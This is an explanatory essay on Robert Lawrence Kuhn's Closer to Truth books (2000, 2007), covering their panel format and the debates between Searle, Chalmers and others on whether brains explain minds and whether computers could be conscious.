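# Robert Lawrence Kuhn's Closer to Truth books on mind and machines

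## How the television discussions became two books

*Closer to Truth* is an American public television series about science and philosophy. Its creator and host, Robert Lawrence Kuhn, edited two books from its early panel discussions: *Closer to Truth: Challenging Current Belief* (McGraw-Hill, 2000) and *Closer To Truth: Science, Meaning, and the Future* (Praeger, 2007). Kuhn holds a doctorate in brain research and, according to the author's note for the 2007 book, worked as an international investment banker and corporate strategist.

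Both books consist mostly of conversations between Kuhn and small panels of scientists, philosophers and writers, who answer him and each other. Readers curious about machine minds can follow the philosophers John Searle and David Chalmers as they argue face to face, in ordinary language, about whether a computer could be conscious. Several panelists, including the artificial intelligence pioneers Marvin Minsky and Edward Feigenbaum, also discussed the future of technology, and one program was about the year 2025. Enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts.

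Kuhn's interest in the mind predates the series. In an interview with Rick Archer on Buddha at the Gas Pump, a program about spirituality, Kuhn recalled choosing brain research as a teenager because he reasoned that people know physics and philosophy only through their brains. Consciousness never came up during his four years of doctoral work in the mid-1960s. Kuhn is also particular that the title is "closer to truth", not "closer to *the* truth", because nobody has the truth yet.

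### The 2000 book

The series began in 2000 with 28 half-hour programs, each a roundtable of four or five guests. In an advance description of Kuhn's *Closer to Truth* (2000), the publisher said the book would have one chapter for each program, arranged in five sections, with commentary by Kuhn, short biographies of the contributors, and dialogue that television viewers had not seen. The publisher also promised a new volume with every season.

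The finished book kept the five sections. In the introduction Kuhn lists them as Mind & Brain, Health & Sex, Creativity & Thinking, Technology & Society, and Universe & Meaning, and describes the conversations as "informal, unrehearsed" and taken from the shows' transcripts. Kuhn wrote that he hoped to return to consciousness, cosmology and creativity each year, but the yearly volumes never appeared. The next series ran in 2003, and the next book came out in 2007.

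The series put transcripts on its website, and in August 2003 a blog reposted several of them, including *Do Brains Make Minds?* (2003), *Strange Physics of the Mind?* (2003) and *What is Parapsychology?* (2003). These follow the text of the 2000 book and are not verbatim records of the broadcasts. *Do Brains Make Minds?* opens by imagining a reader deciding whether to "continue reading this book", and passages that a Goodreads reviewer copied from pages 23 and 71 of the printed book match the online text almost word for word. Quotations from the 2000 book below follow the online text. Bevin Chu, not Kuhn, wrote the "Editor's Comments" attacking materialism at the end of the repost of *Do Brains Make Minds?*

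### One chapter from start to finish

*Do Brains Make Minds?* shows how Kuhn built a chapter. It begins with a short essay, consisting almost entirely of questions, that introduces the **mind-body problem** of how people's thoughts relate to their brains. Kuhn asks what sets the human brain apart from a chimp's, a dolphin's or a computer's, and whether neuroscience can explain love, ambition or music.

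The text then introduces the participants, each with a job title and a summary of their views, so the reader knows roughly who will disagree with whom before the discussion begins. Barry Beyerstein, a neuropsychologist, "is a skeptic who does not believe in anything nonphysical." Chalmers holds that matching brain states to mental events does not prove that the brain causes the mind. Marilyn Schlitz, an anthropologist and parapsychologist, asserts that people can have experiences outside the brain. Searle works on how the brain causes experience, and Fred Alan Wolf, a theoretical physicist, speculates that reality is more like a spiritual dream than a physical thing.

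The dialogue takes up most of the chapter. Kuhn starts by asking Beyerstein whether the brain produces the mind as the kidneys produce urine, and Beyerstein accepts the comparison. The discussion then turns to whether correlations between brain and mind could ever amount to an explanation, then to out-of-body experiences, to dolphins, dogs and language, and finally to computers.

Explanations in square brackets interrupt the speech throughout. Most are harmless, such as a surname after a first name or a few words on what a neurotransmitter is, but some affect the argument. When Chalmers imagines replacing a brain with silicon chips, one neuron at a time, a bracket adds the assumption that each chip works just as the old neuron did. The argument depends on that assumption, and a reader cannot tell whether Chalmers said it or Kuhn added it later. In *Strange Physics of the Mind?*, Wolf describes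 a kind of feedback in quantum systems that physicists never thought possible, and a bracket inside the sentence adds "and most still don't", an editor's objection that Wolf can no longer answer.

Near the end, Kuhn asks everyone to predict what the relationship between mind and brain will be in a hundred years. Each guest answers in a few sentences. Beyerstein expects that groups like this one will still be having the same argument.

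Kuhn ends the chapter with a comment that does not choose a winner. He suggests that people may be "forever limited" here because they must use the mind to explain the mind. That circularity alone does not show that the task is hopeless, since people use their eyes to study eyes and manage well enough. But the comment is typical of the book, in which Kuhn treats the conflict itself as the source of progress.

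### Kuhn in the chair

Kuhn took an active part in the discussions. In *Do Brains Make Minds?* he repeatedly asks Chalmers whether any discovery about the brain could convince him of materialism. Chalmers keeps replying that the data will only ever show correlations, and that interpreting them is a question for philosophy. Kuhn then asks Beyerstein what evidence could make him give up materialism. Asking both men the same kind of question reveals that Beyerstein also thinks the problem is fundamentally philosophical, which might not have been clear from their speeches alone.

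Kuhn also had a habit of restating a guest's view in a bolder form and waiting for a reaction. Sometimes this made the view clearer. When he summed up Schlitz as saying that neuroscience will never form a true picture of reality without the data of parapsychology, Searle heard a stronger claim, that experiences can happen outside the brain, and Schlitz agreed that she meant this. At other times the restatement distorted the view. When Kuhn told Searle that he was "reducing" the difference between humans and animals to language, Searle objected to the word, and Kuhn cheerfully admitted to trying to make a reductionist of him. A panelist's own lines are therefore a more reliable guide to their position than Kuhn's paraphrase.

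The great merit of the format is that speakers can object to each other immediately. When Searle argues that a computer only shuffles symbols and so understands nothing, Chalmers replies at once that a look inside a brain shows only neurons interacting, and no meaning there either. In journal articles that exchange might take years, and each author could choose which objections to answer.

The discussion format has drawbacks, though. Turns are short, so guests may not get to explain a point fully. When Searle tries to explain why a computer simulating the effects of cocaine would not get high, Wolf interrupts twice with "So what?" before Searle can finish.

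The speakers also give no references. In *What is Parapsychology?* the psychologist Charles Tart responds to the worry that researchers publish only their successes. He says every person on earth would have had to run ten failed experiments a day for five thousand years to cancel out the published results. Nobody asks where this figure comes from, and Kuhn moves on to define "meta-analysis", the pooling of many studies.

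The panels are also a poor sample of expert opinion, because Kuhn chose guests who would disagree, which makes for lively television. Of the five people discussing whether brains make minds, one is a parapsychologist and another thinks that reality is a dream. Beyerstein is the only brain scientist. After the discussion turns to computers, he does not speak again until the predictions, and he does not mention computers there. The programs about the mind also relied on a small group of guests. In 2000, Searle, Schlitz and Wolf each appeared on four panels, and Chalmers on three.

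### The terms the panelists use

Kuhn defined terms as they came up, usually in a sentence and sometimes too quickly.

**Materialism** is the view that only the physical is real, so the mind is either the brain or something the brain does. Kuhn's definition in *Do Brains Make Minds?* adds that materialists regard mind and consciousness as "artifacts or illusions". Some do, but a materialist can also hold that thoughts are both real and physical. Beyerstein's comparison with the kidneys suggests this second view, since the urine they produce is real.

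**Dualism** is the view that something nonphysical is needed to explain the mind. It need not involve a soul that could exist without the body, though the word often suggests one. Kuhn describes Chalmers as treating consciousness as a basic element of reality, alongside mass and energy.

In philosophy, a **zombie** is an imagined being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experience at all. Kuhn's description of it as lacking "self-awareness" is misleading, because a dog that never thinks about itself still feels pain. Chalmers says in the same conversation that animals are conscious, while self-consciousness came to humans with language and the word "I".

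The most important distinction for machines is between **consciousness**, which means having experiences, and **intelligence**, the ability to solve problems. The panelists do not always keep the two apart. When asked whether dolphins are conscious, Beyerstein says yes and cites research on their problem-solving, which is primarily evidence of intelligence. Searle is more careful. He says that his dog Ludwig cannot keep up with him in philosophy but is conscious, while a computer is not, and that no amount of extra computing power will change that. Whether or not he is right about computers, the example shows why making a machine intelligent would be a different achievement from making it conscious.

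### The 2007 book

The second book, *Closer To Truth: Science, Meaning, and the Future*, came from a single series of 15 programs broadcast in 2003. It has a chapter for each program, but in a different order. The discussion of consciousness was the twelfth program and became the third chapter, while a discussion of science and religion moved from second to last. Kuhn also retitled a few. "Is Consciousness Definable?" became "Is Consciousness an Illusion?", which is a different and more provocative question, since something can be hard to define without being an illusion. "How Does Basic Science Defend America?" became a chapter on how basic science supports national security.

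Kuhn added a foreword, an introduction, a glossary and a closing essay, "Why Ultimate Reality Works for Us", to the dialogues. The essay discusses why there is a universe like ours. It shares its subtitle, "Toward a Taxonomy of Possible Explanations", with an article that Kuhn published in *Skeptic* magazine the same year. A blog post, *Why is there something rather than nothing?* (2007), reproduces headings from that article. Kuhn's first group of explanations assumes that there is only one universe. Under the headings in this group, the question may be meaningless, or the universe may be a brute fact with no reason behind it, may have had to be this way or nearly so, or may explain itself. Another heading is "temporal selection". In *Levels of Nothing* (2013), Kuhn counted some 27 candidate explanations in the article.

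Kuhn had thought about why anything exists since he was about twelve, when, as he told Archer, the thought that there might have been nothing at all frightened him badly. As in the roundtables, the method is to collect the rival answers and set them next to each other. Kuhn later did the same for theories of consciousness, in a catalog that began with about 225 and has since grown to more than 400.

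These are the chapters in the two books that bear most directly on minds or machines, with the 2000 chapters under the titles of their programs:

| Book | Chapter | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | What Is Consciousness? | Chalmers, Schlitz, Searle, Trefil, Wolf |
| 2000 | Do Brains Make Minds? | Beyerstein, Chalmers, Schlitz, Searle, Wolf |
| 2000 | Strange Physics of the Mind? | Benford, Chalmers, Searle, Trefil, Wolf |
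| 2000 | Can Science Seek the Soul? | Brown, Radin, Searle, Tart, Wolf |
| 2000 | How Does Technology Transform Thinking? | Fukuyama, Kosko, Kozmetsky, Minsky, Murray |
| 2000 | How Does Technology Transform Society? | Benford, Fukuyama, Kozmetsky, Minsky, Stock |
| 2000 | Will the Internet Change Humanity? | Fukuyama, Geis, Kosko, Murray |
| 2000 | Can We See the Near Future—Year 2025? | de Bono, Feigenbaum, Kosko, Molitor, Murray |
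| 2000 | Can We Imagine the Far Future—Year 3000? | de Bono, Kosko, Molitor, Murray |
| 2000 | Will Intelligence Fill This Universe? | Ayala, Benford, Lederman, Murray, Tipler |
| 2007 | Is Science Fiction Science? | Brin, Butler, Crichton |
| 2007 | Is Consciousness an Illusion? | Bogen, Brothers, Hameroff, Koch |
| 2007 | Will Computers Take a Quantum Leap? | DiVincenzo, Lloyd, Whaley |
| 2007 | Can Religion Withstand Technology? | Iqbal, Miller, Shermer |

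The 2000 series also had two programs on extrasensory perception, and the 2007 book has chapters on autism and psychiatry, which concern the mind but have little to do with machines.

### Reception

Reviewers treated the 2007 book, *Closer To Truth*, as an introduction for general readers. A bookseller's page quotes three reviews. *Choice* recommended it to general readers, students in their first years of college and those in two-year technical programs, and said the discussions "do not go into great scientific detail". *The Bookwatch* thought it better than similar titles, and *SciTech Book News* mainly listed its topics. Booksellers quote the favorable parts of reviews, so the praise counts for less, but the remark in *Choice* about detail is fair and applies equally to the 2000 book. The earlier book's reception is less well documented. On Goodreads it has 17 ratings, averaging a little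 under four stars out of five, and one review, from 2024, which is almost entirely quotations from the panelists.

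## Whether the brain explains the mind

Most of the guests in *Do Brains Make Minds?* accept that brains and minds are closely linked. Before Kuhn turns the discussion to computers, they argue about whether the brain produces the mind and, if it does, whether a full account of how it does so would explain why people have experiences at all.

### Five answers

Barry Beyerstein gives the simplest answer, that the brain produces thought as the kidney produces urine. He sees nothing in neuroscience that requires a nonphysical explanation, and he promises to change his mind if he finds something that does not fit this view.

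As positive evidence, Beyerstein also points out that new mental abilities appear across mammals as brains become larger, more complicated and more interconnected. Kuhn objects that dolphins have bigger brains than people. Beyerstein replies that size isn't the only factor, and that much of the dolphin's brain serves hearing. Chalmers and Searle think the main human advantage is language. Searle says animals can form pairs, but falling in love requires a vocabulary, as do money, marriage and government. This suggests that minds depend on brains, which is a weaker claim than saying that brains are all there is to minds.

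The kidney comparison has an obvious weakness, because anyone can collect and examine urine but only the thinker has the thought. This difference is central to John Searle's view. He holds that brain processes cause mental states and that consciousness has a "first-person ontology", meaning that a pain exists only for whoever feels it, whereas anyone can examine a brain state. Searle concludes that science cannot reduce consciousness to brain states, even though brain states cause it.

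According to Searle, nobody knows how brain processes cause consciousness. He calls this the "hard problem", borrowing David Chalmers's term, but he wants to know only the mechanism, while Chalmers also wants to know why any mechanism should come with experience. A scientist might trace the light from a tomato through the eye to the visual cortex, and from there to the spoken word "red", and still wonder why seeing the tomato feels like anything.

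Chalmers says he started out as a materialist. He expects brain researchers to find better and better correlations between brain states and experiences, but he doubts that these correlations will explain the experiences.

The parapsychologist Marilyn Schlitz thinks that experimental data already show the mind reaching beyond the brain. The physicist Fred Alan Wolf pictures reality as the dream of a great spirit of which everyone is part. He accepts that mind and brain are correlated, but only as a moving car is correlated with its driver.

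The fact that brain damage disrupts behavior would not by itself refute Wolf's comparison, because a broken engine stops the journey without hurting the driver. But Beyerstein replies that changing someone's brain changes their consciousness, and the text gives coffee and alcohol as examples. If Wolf's comparison held, alcohol should affect the engine but not the driver. Wolf answers only that Beyerstein doesn't know that changing the brain changes consciousness.

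### Correlation, cause and explanation

The main dispute is between Chalmers and Searle, and Kuhn slightly muddles it. Chalmers begins by saying that a correlation is not an *explanation*. Kuhn restates this as the familiar warning that correlation is not *cause*, which is a different claim and much easier to attack. Chalmers goes along with the change and soon predicts that all the evidence will be about correlation, "not about cause".

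Searle argues against this view using the germ theory of disease. In Vienna, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis first found a correlation among his obstetric patients and then found a cause. Searle expects neuroscience to move from correlations to causes in the same way. He thinks people will then stop using old categories such as materialism and dualism.

The history supports Searle more strongly than he has time to explain. Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining women in labor, and deaths fell sharply. Scientists often separate causes from correlations by intervening in this way, and they can intervene on brains too. Chalmers gives no reason why such experiments could never identify causes, so Searle wins this part of the argument.

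But the germ theory does not answer Chalmers's original point. Suppose neuroscientists found a pattern of brain activity that always produced pain, and showed that stopping the pattern always stopped the pain. They would have a cause, but they could still ask why that pattern hurts when it might have performed the same function without any feeling. No similar question seems to remain once doctors understand how an infection produces a fever. Searle partly concedes this when he says that a classical reduction is impossible. He adds that no one on the panel really wants more than a solid scientific explanation, but Chalmers plainly does.

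Chalmers's position also has a drawback. He says that whether a correlation explains anything is strictly a philosophical question. If so, brain research can neither refute nor support him, and his case has to rest on philosophical argument. He mentions that there may be "systematic reasons" for a permanent gulf between the physical and the mental, but he never says what they are, because Kuhn keeps asking about data.

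Chalmers and Searle differ less in their predictions for the next hundred years than in their arguments, and one discovery could plausibly fit both predictions. Chalmers expects a set of abstract principles that explain the correlations between brain and mind, and Searle expects that we will know which correlates are causes.

The difference between correlation and cause comes up again in *Can Science Seek the Soul?*, where the psychologist Warren Brown, a committed Christian, argues that Christianity can do without a nonphysical soul. His example is temporal lobe epilepsy, in which some patients have experiences that seem religious. When Kuhn says the condition sometimes causes these experiences, Brown corrects him, saying researchers have found only an association. Brown still thinks the physical brain is enough to account for human thought and behavior. Searle, on the same panel, no more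 expects to have a soul after his brain is gone than to have digestion after his stomach is gone.

### The evidence from parapsychology

Schlitz refers to her data in *Do Brains Make Minds?* without describing them, but she explains the experiments in *What is Parapsychology?*. A volunteer sits in one room while equipment records the electrical activity of their skin, which lie detectors also measure. In a distant room, a healer tries at random moments to influence the volunteer's body, for example by calming it. The volunteer does not know when this is happening. Schlitz compares the periods when the healer was trying with those when the healer was not. She says that about forty such experiments, taken together, give strong statistical support for some exchange of information between the two people.

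Schlitz's best evidence is a collaboration with Richard Wiseman, a well-known skeptic. They worked in his laboratory with the same equipment, randomization method and pool of volunteers, and each ran half the sessions. Schlitz got a statistically significant result and Wiseman did not. When they repeated the experiment in her laboratory, the same thing happened.

Schlitz suggests that the experimenter's own beliefs may affect the outcome. This makes her claim difficult to test, because a skeptic's failure to find the effect would count as evidence for it. Luck or an unnoticed flaw in how one of the two experimenters ran the sessions could also explain why only one of them found the effect.

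Beyerstein says that his students have spent twenty years trying to replicate classic parapsychology experiments, without success. In case his own doubts were to blame, he gave the equipment to students who wanted to prove him wrong and let them work without him. They found nothing either. He adds that a statistically significant result makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the real one might be a recording error, fraud, or information leaking through the ordinary senses.

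The physicist James Trefil adds that scientists were very skeptical that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs until the data changed their minds. Parapsychologists have had a century to convince scientists with data and have not done so.

In *Do Brains Make Minds?* Schlitz agrees that people can have experiences outside the brain. Her experiments, even if they are sound, show only that one person can affect another by an unknown route. Nobody on the panel points out that both people's experiences could still be happening in their brains. Dean Radin, himself a parapsychologist, is more careful about a related question in *Can Science Seek the Soul?* He doubts that there is good evidence for life after death, and he notes that telepathy would offer a rival explanation, since a medium who seemed to be hearing from the dead might be reading the minds of living relatives.

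Searle replies to Schlitz that he has seen no good evidence for experiences outside the brain, and that he would rather first find out how the brain produces ordinary ones. Kuhn asks why anyone should wait if the evidence might overturn the whole subject. Searle answers that conclusive data would change things, but that neuroscience has none.

### Quantum theories of mind

In *Strange Physics of the Mind?*, the panel considers whether quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and their parts, could help explain the mind. According to the theory, an electron can be in two places at once, but whenever someone looks, it is in only one. Chalmers says this is why anyone already hoping to find a role for the mind in physics would look to quantum mechanics.

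Trefil starts to say that the electron's interaction with something else produces a single result. Wolf disagrees because interactions obey the ordinary rules of quantum mechanics and only lead to more overlapping possibilities, so he thinks observation must produce the single result. Wolf has identified a real puzzle that physicists still argue about, but he has not shown that a *conscious* observer solves it. His position also fits poorly with his fondness for parallel worlds, since in the usual version of that theory every outcome happens and no observer has to select one.

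Searle objects that there is as much quantum mechanics in a table as in a brain, and tables are not conscious. Anyone who wants a quantum theory of consciousness must therefore say what is special about brains. This objection works well against Wolf's loose analogies between quantum states and dreams, but less well against the mathematician Roger Penrose, whose ideas Kuhn describes to the panel. Penrose looks for quantum effects in microtubules, tiny structures inside brain cells, so he at least proposes something special. Searle's other complaint, that no experiment supports such theories, would apply to Penrose too.

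Chalmers might be less troubled by the idea of a conscious table. He points out that physics describes how things affect each other but not what they are in themselves. Since nobody understands the inner nature of matter or the mind, he suggests that perhaps mind is part of what matter is. He says he doesn't know whether mind is everywhere, the view called panpsychism, but he thinks it is good to open up the idea, "at least, after a few drinks late at night". For now, he thinks researchers should concentrate on neuroscience, and he warns that a quantum theory of mind would not be true just because it was important.

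### The 2007 chapter

Kuhn had already devoted a program to defining consciousness in 2000. The summary in *What is Consciousness?*, a listing by the New York public television station CUNY TV, attributes to experts the view that consciousness is part of the mind "but not of the brain". At least one panelist, Searle, believed the opposite.

For the program that became "Is Consciousness an Illusion?" in the 2007 book, Kuhn invited four medical doctors and brain scientists: Joseph Bogen, Leslie Brothers, Stuart Hameroff and Christof Koch. They also failed to agree. In its summary of *Is Consciousness Definable?*, CUNY TV complains of "too many definitions" and calls getting the guests to agree a "fun but hopeless task". According to the official description on the Closer to Truth website, they disagree from the start about how to describe consciousness and why it should include sensory inputs,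 experiences and people's inner lives.

They also discussed zombies, which the description defines as beings that can perform certain tasks while unaware of their surroundings, whereas a philosopher's zombie does everything a person does. The weaker kind is more useful to scientists because, if someone can do a task without awareness, researchers can compare brain activity during the task with and without awareness. They can't make that comparison with the philosopher's zombie because it is imaginary.

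All four guests agreed that it was productive to study how the brain reacts to anesthesia and how it makes choices. Anesthesia is a good example of what Searle had asked for, because a doctor can take away a patient's consciousness and bring it back. Researchers can therefore study an intervention as well as a correlation, although anesthetics also change many other things in the brain. The program ended with a lively exchange about whether measuring the activity of nerve cells was relevant, whether quantum mechanics plays a role in consciousness, and what molecular biology could do to help the brain.

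Searle later reviewed Koch's book *The Quest for Consciousness* in The New York Review of Books and called it the best book on the subject by a neuroscientist that he had seen in several years. He described the research program Koch shared with Francis Crick as finding correlations, checking whether they are causal, and then building a theory. Searle had described almost exactly the same steps to Chalmers when talking about germs.

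### How the forecasts look now

In *Do Brains Make Minds?*, Searle predicted that within fifty years scientists would know the **neural correlates of consciousness**, the brain activity that regularly accompanies conscious experiences. He thought that in a hundred years they would know which of these correlates were causes.

Koch had been more optimistic than Searle. In 1998 he bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years, and in June 2023 he conceded. His loss suggests that this first step is harder than he expected, though it doesn't refute Searle, who allowed until about 2050.

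A large experiment published in *Nature* in 2025 shows some of the difficulty. The Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, tested two of the theories against predictions agreed in advance. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the front of the brain plays a major part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another as a whole, and its supporters expect to find the basis of consciousness mainly in the back of the brain.

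The researchers showed images to 256 people for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with two kinds of scanner and with electrodes inside the skull. Some of each theory's predictions were correct. But the researchers did not find the lasting synchronization at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted. They also mostly did not find the burst of activity that workspace theory predicted would occur at the front of the brain when an image disappeared.

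So far, the pessimistic forecasts have been the most accurate. In *Strange Physics of the Mind?* Chalmers thought that a century would most likely bring a collection of more detailed theories but still no consensus. Beyerstein expected people to keep holding the same opposing opinions. Kuhn supplied some evidence for this in the CUNY TV program *Can Brain Alone Explain Consciousness?* (2017), in which he followed Searle and Chalmers over 15 years and asked whether philosophy of mind had made progress. In the Francis Crick Institute's podcast *What is consciousness?* (2025), the physicist Brian Cox said that science was still "nowhere near" an account of consciousness.

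### Kuhn's conclusion

In *Can Brain Explain Mind?* (2009), an essay posted on Science and Religion Today, Kuhn wrote that he was sure only that the choice is stark and that the mind is either the brain alone or more than the brain. Searle is hard to place on either side because he thinks that the brain causes the mind but that the mind cannot be reduced to the brain.

Kuhn ended the 2000 chapter worrying that people must use the mind to explain the mind. But his guests had described a more specific obstacle: scientists examine brains from the outside, and an experience exists only for the person having it. A scientist with a completely different kind of mind would face the same obstacle when studying human brains.

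## Whether a computer could be conscious

In *Do Brains Make Minds?*, Kuhn asks the panel whether supercomputers many generations from now could become conscious. Searle answers that running a program can never be enough to make a computer conscious. Chalmers thinks that a machine with the right structure would be conscious. They argue about this for much of the rest of the chapter.

### The Chinese Room

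Searle's argument has four steps, though he leaves the third unstated:

1. A computer is a device for manipulating formal symbols, usually zeros and ones. "Formal" means that only the shapes of the symbols matter.
2. Manipulating symbols by their shapes does not give them any meaning.
3. Thoughts have meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

To support the second step, Searle describes the **Chinese Room**. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book, which is a computer program for answering questions in Chinese. When Chinese symbols come in, he looks up which symbols to give back and hands them out. People outside might think he understood Chinese, but he doesn't know a word of it. He argues that if he can run the whole program without understanding Chinese, no computer understands Chinese by running it either, because manipulating symbols is all any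 computer can do.

Searle had published the thought experiment twenty years earlier, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He aimed it at claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The programs could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although that isn't in the story. Searle did not object to using such programs to study the mind, only to the claim that they literally understood the story.

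Language models can now hold long conversations in Chinese, which no program could do in 1980 or 2000. This doesn't refute Searle, who assumed that the room's answers would be as good as a native speaker's.

A more serious problem is that Kuhn asked about consciousness, while the Chinese Room is about understanding. The man in the room is conscious the whole time, and Searle considers his dog Ludwig conscious even though Ludwig understands no Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the 1980 argument does not directly support Searle's later conclusions about consciousness, and a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

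### Replies to Searle

Chalmers objects that neurons show no meaning either, yet they produce a mind. Searle answers that the brain is a causal mechanism, whereas computation is an abstract process that currently runs on silicon but could run on anything. Chalmers points out that a computer is a causal mechanism too, with voltages and chips that act on one another.

Searle and Chalmers are talking about different things here. A computer running a program has physical effects that the program on paper lacks. Searle can accept this and still say that the computer's voltages are irrelevant, because the same program could run on equipment that has none. In 1980 he imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes connected like the neurons of a Chinese speaker, and found it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. Chalmers replied in 1995 that a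 hundred billion neurons do produce consciousness, though that seems just as strange.

Nobody on the panel gives the most common published reply, which is that the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rule book, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle had answered this in 1980. He imagined the man memorizing the rules, doing all the work in his head and walking around outdoors. Searle argued that the man would then be the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

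But a stronger version of the reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the virtual mind reply, holds that running the program might create a second mind, separate from the man's. Marvin Minsky, who appears in Kuhn's programs on technology, was among the first to suggest this. The philosopher David Cole imagines a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in the two languages express different memories and beliefs, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. If these are minds, neither can be the mind of the man running the program. Chalmers takes a similar view and calls the man a mere "demon" who makes the steps happen.

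Searle complained that the systems reply assumes that the system understands. Its defenders must explain why a second mind would exist alongside the man's. But Searle set out to prove that running a program is not enough for understanding, and his example shows only that the man does not understand. The Chinese Room is a good reason to doubt that fluent answers prove understanding, though it doesn't rule out a program that understands.

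### Replacing the brain with chips

Chalmers's own argument in the chapter is **neuron replacement**. He says that what matters to the mind is "not the meat" but the patterns that the meat forms, and he asks what would happen if silicon chips gradually took over from his neurons:

1. Someone replaces one neuron with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The rest of the brain works as before.
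2. They replace a neighboring neuron. The two chips can now communicate digitally, so only the connections to the remaining neurons involve the brain's chemistry.
3. They continue until no neurons are left. The person still walks, talks and describes their experiences just as they always did.

Kuhn asks whether replacing a conscious person's neurons with chips might turn that person into a zombie. Chalmers responds by asking why his consciousness should slowly fade out as the chips replaced his neurons.

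There is a detailed argument behind that. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) supposes that Kuhn is right and that the silicon version has no experiences. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) The experiences must then disappear somewhere between the original person and the silicon version, and this could happen in two ways.

Conscious experiences might vanish all at once when a chip replaces one particular neuron. Switching back and forth between that neuron and its chip would then make a whole field of experience disappear and reappear. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely because no known fundamental law of nature has such an abrupt jump.

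The experiences might instead fade gradually as chips replace the neurons. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the replacement and watching a basketball game. The players wear bright red and yellow, but Joe sees only a tepid pink and a murky brown, and he hears the crowd's roar as a distant rumble. Since his chips do everything the neurons did, he still exclaims about the bright uniforms and may complain about the noise. He is rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks this is also very unlikely and concludes that the experiences would probably not fade at all, so the silicon version would be conscious too.

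Chalmers also applies this reasoning to the Chinese Room. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job. These people gradually take over each other's work, keeping written records, until one person does everything. He argues that if the brain's organization has survived, so have the experiences, although they do not belong to the person with the records.

People often give a weaker version of the neuron replacement argument. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference to consciousness, so replacing every neuron one at a time leaves a conscious silicon brain. Similar reasoning would prove that one grain of sand is a heap, since taking a grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. Chalmers avoids this mistake by allowing that small changes could add up to a large one. He argues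 instead that someone in Joe's position would be too strange to believe in.

The same paper presents the argument as a challenge to theories that treat the mind as nonphysical, but Chalmers holds such a theory himself. He thinks laws of nature connect certain kinds of organization with experience. Those laws could apply to silicon as well as brains.

### Can Joe be wrong about his own experience?

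In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle had imagined a different outcome, in which a patient whose brain is gradually being replaced by silicon chips goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers has a good answer. The remaining neurons do exactly what they would have done anyway, and the chips do what the replaced neurons would have done, so nothing in the patient's head could correspond to the new panic.

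Searle made his better objection in *Consciousness and the Philosophers* (Chalmers and Searle, 1997), a bad-tempered exchange in The New York Review of Books. Chalmers thought it absurd that people could undergo enormous changes in experience without noticing. Searle replied that by "notice" Chalmers meant only a nonconscious process in the brain. Chalmers was therefore assuming that this process and the experience always match, which is what he was trying to prove.

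Searle has a point. People are usually right about whether they are seeing bright red, but every known example comes from someone with an ordinary brain. The dispute is over whether this would still be true of someone whose brain was half silicon.

In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) has since found a way to avoid both of Chalmers's unlikely outcomes. Suppose someone replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, bit by bit. At some point it will be unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, although it will never be a bronze of anybody else. Mogensen suggests that consciousness might be like this, if an experience is a particular pattern of activity in a brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is *brain* activity.

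On this view Joe never sees pale pink. There is no definite answer to whether he still has his original, vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. So nobody is ever both clearly conscious and badly mistaken about what they are experiencing, and experience does not definitely stop at any particular neuron.

This reply assumes that there can be borderline cases of consciousness and that conscious brain activity works as a whole. Mogensen admits that both assumptions are controversial. If the second were false, someone could replace only Joe's neurons for vision, and he would clearly hear the crowd while being blind without knowing it.

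I find the bronze statue comparison persuasive as far as it goes, but it shows only that silicon *might* lack consciousness.

Searle could not easily use the reply either, because, according to Mogensen, he and Chalmers are among the philosophers who think consciousness has no borderline cases.

### What the chips would have to copy

Chalmers argues in the chapter that if a computer can take on any structure, and if structure is what generates consciousness, then the right structure will eventually make a computer conscious. This conditional is true, but Searle denies that structure generates consciousness. Chalmers believes it does because of the neuron replacement argument, so his case is only as strong as that argument. He adds that the personal computers of the time "aren't even close".

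Another question is whether a chip could do a neuron's job. Kuhn suggests that the brain might work partly through broad electrical fields, or by bathing its neurons in a "chemical soup" that carries information. Some critics of digital consciousness now make a similar objection, that brains do more than fire signals between neurons. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) distinguishes two readings of this objection. It might mean only that a conscious computer would have to copy more of what the brain does, which Chalmers can accept, since he would replace those other parts too. Or it might mean that the chemistry itself matters, in which case no silicon copy would be conscious, however exact.

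### Simulated cocaine and causal powers

When Kuhn asks what brains have that computers lack, Searle gives the example of cocaine, which changes a person's conscious state by changing how certain neurotransmitters work. Searle says he could simulate the chemical process on his home computer, but the computer would not get high. He had made the same point in 1980 about simulated fires and rainstorms, which don't burn anything down or leave anyone wet.

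Chalmers asks who is to say that a computer couldn't have the experience. Searle's examples don't settle this, because some simulations do reproduce the real thing, as when a simulated pocket calculator really adds. The two men disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce, or more like addition, which it does. It is also easy to deny that Searle's home computer has the experience, since it would be simulating some chemistry and not a whole brain on the drug.

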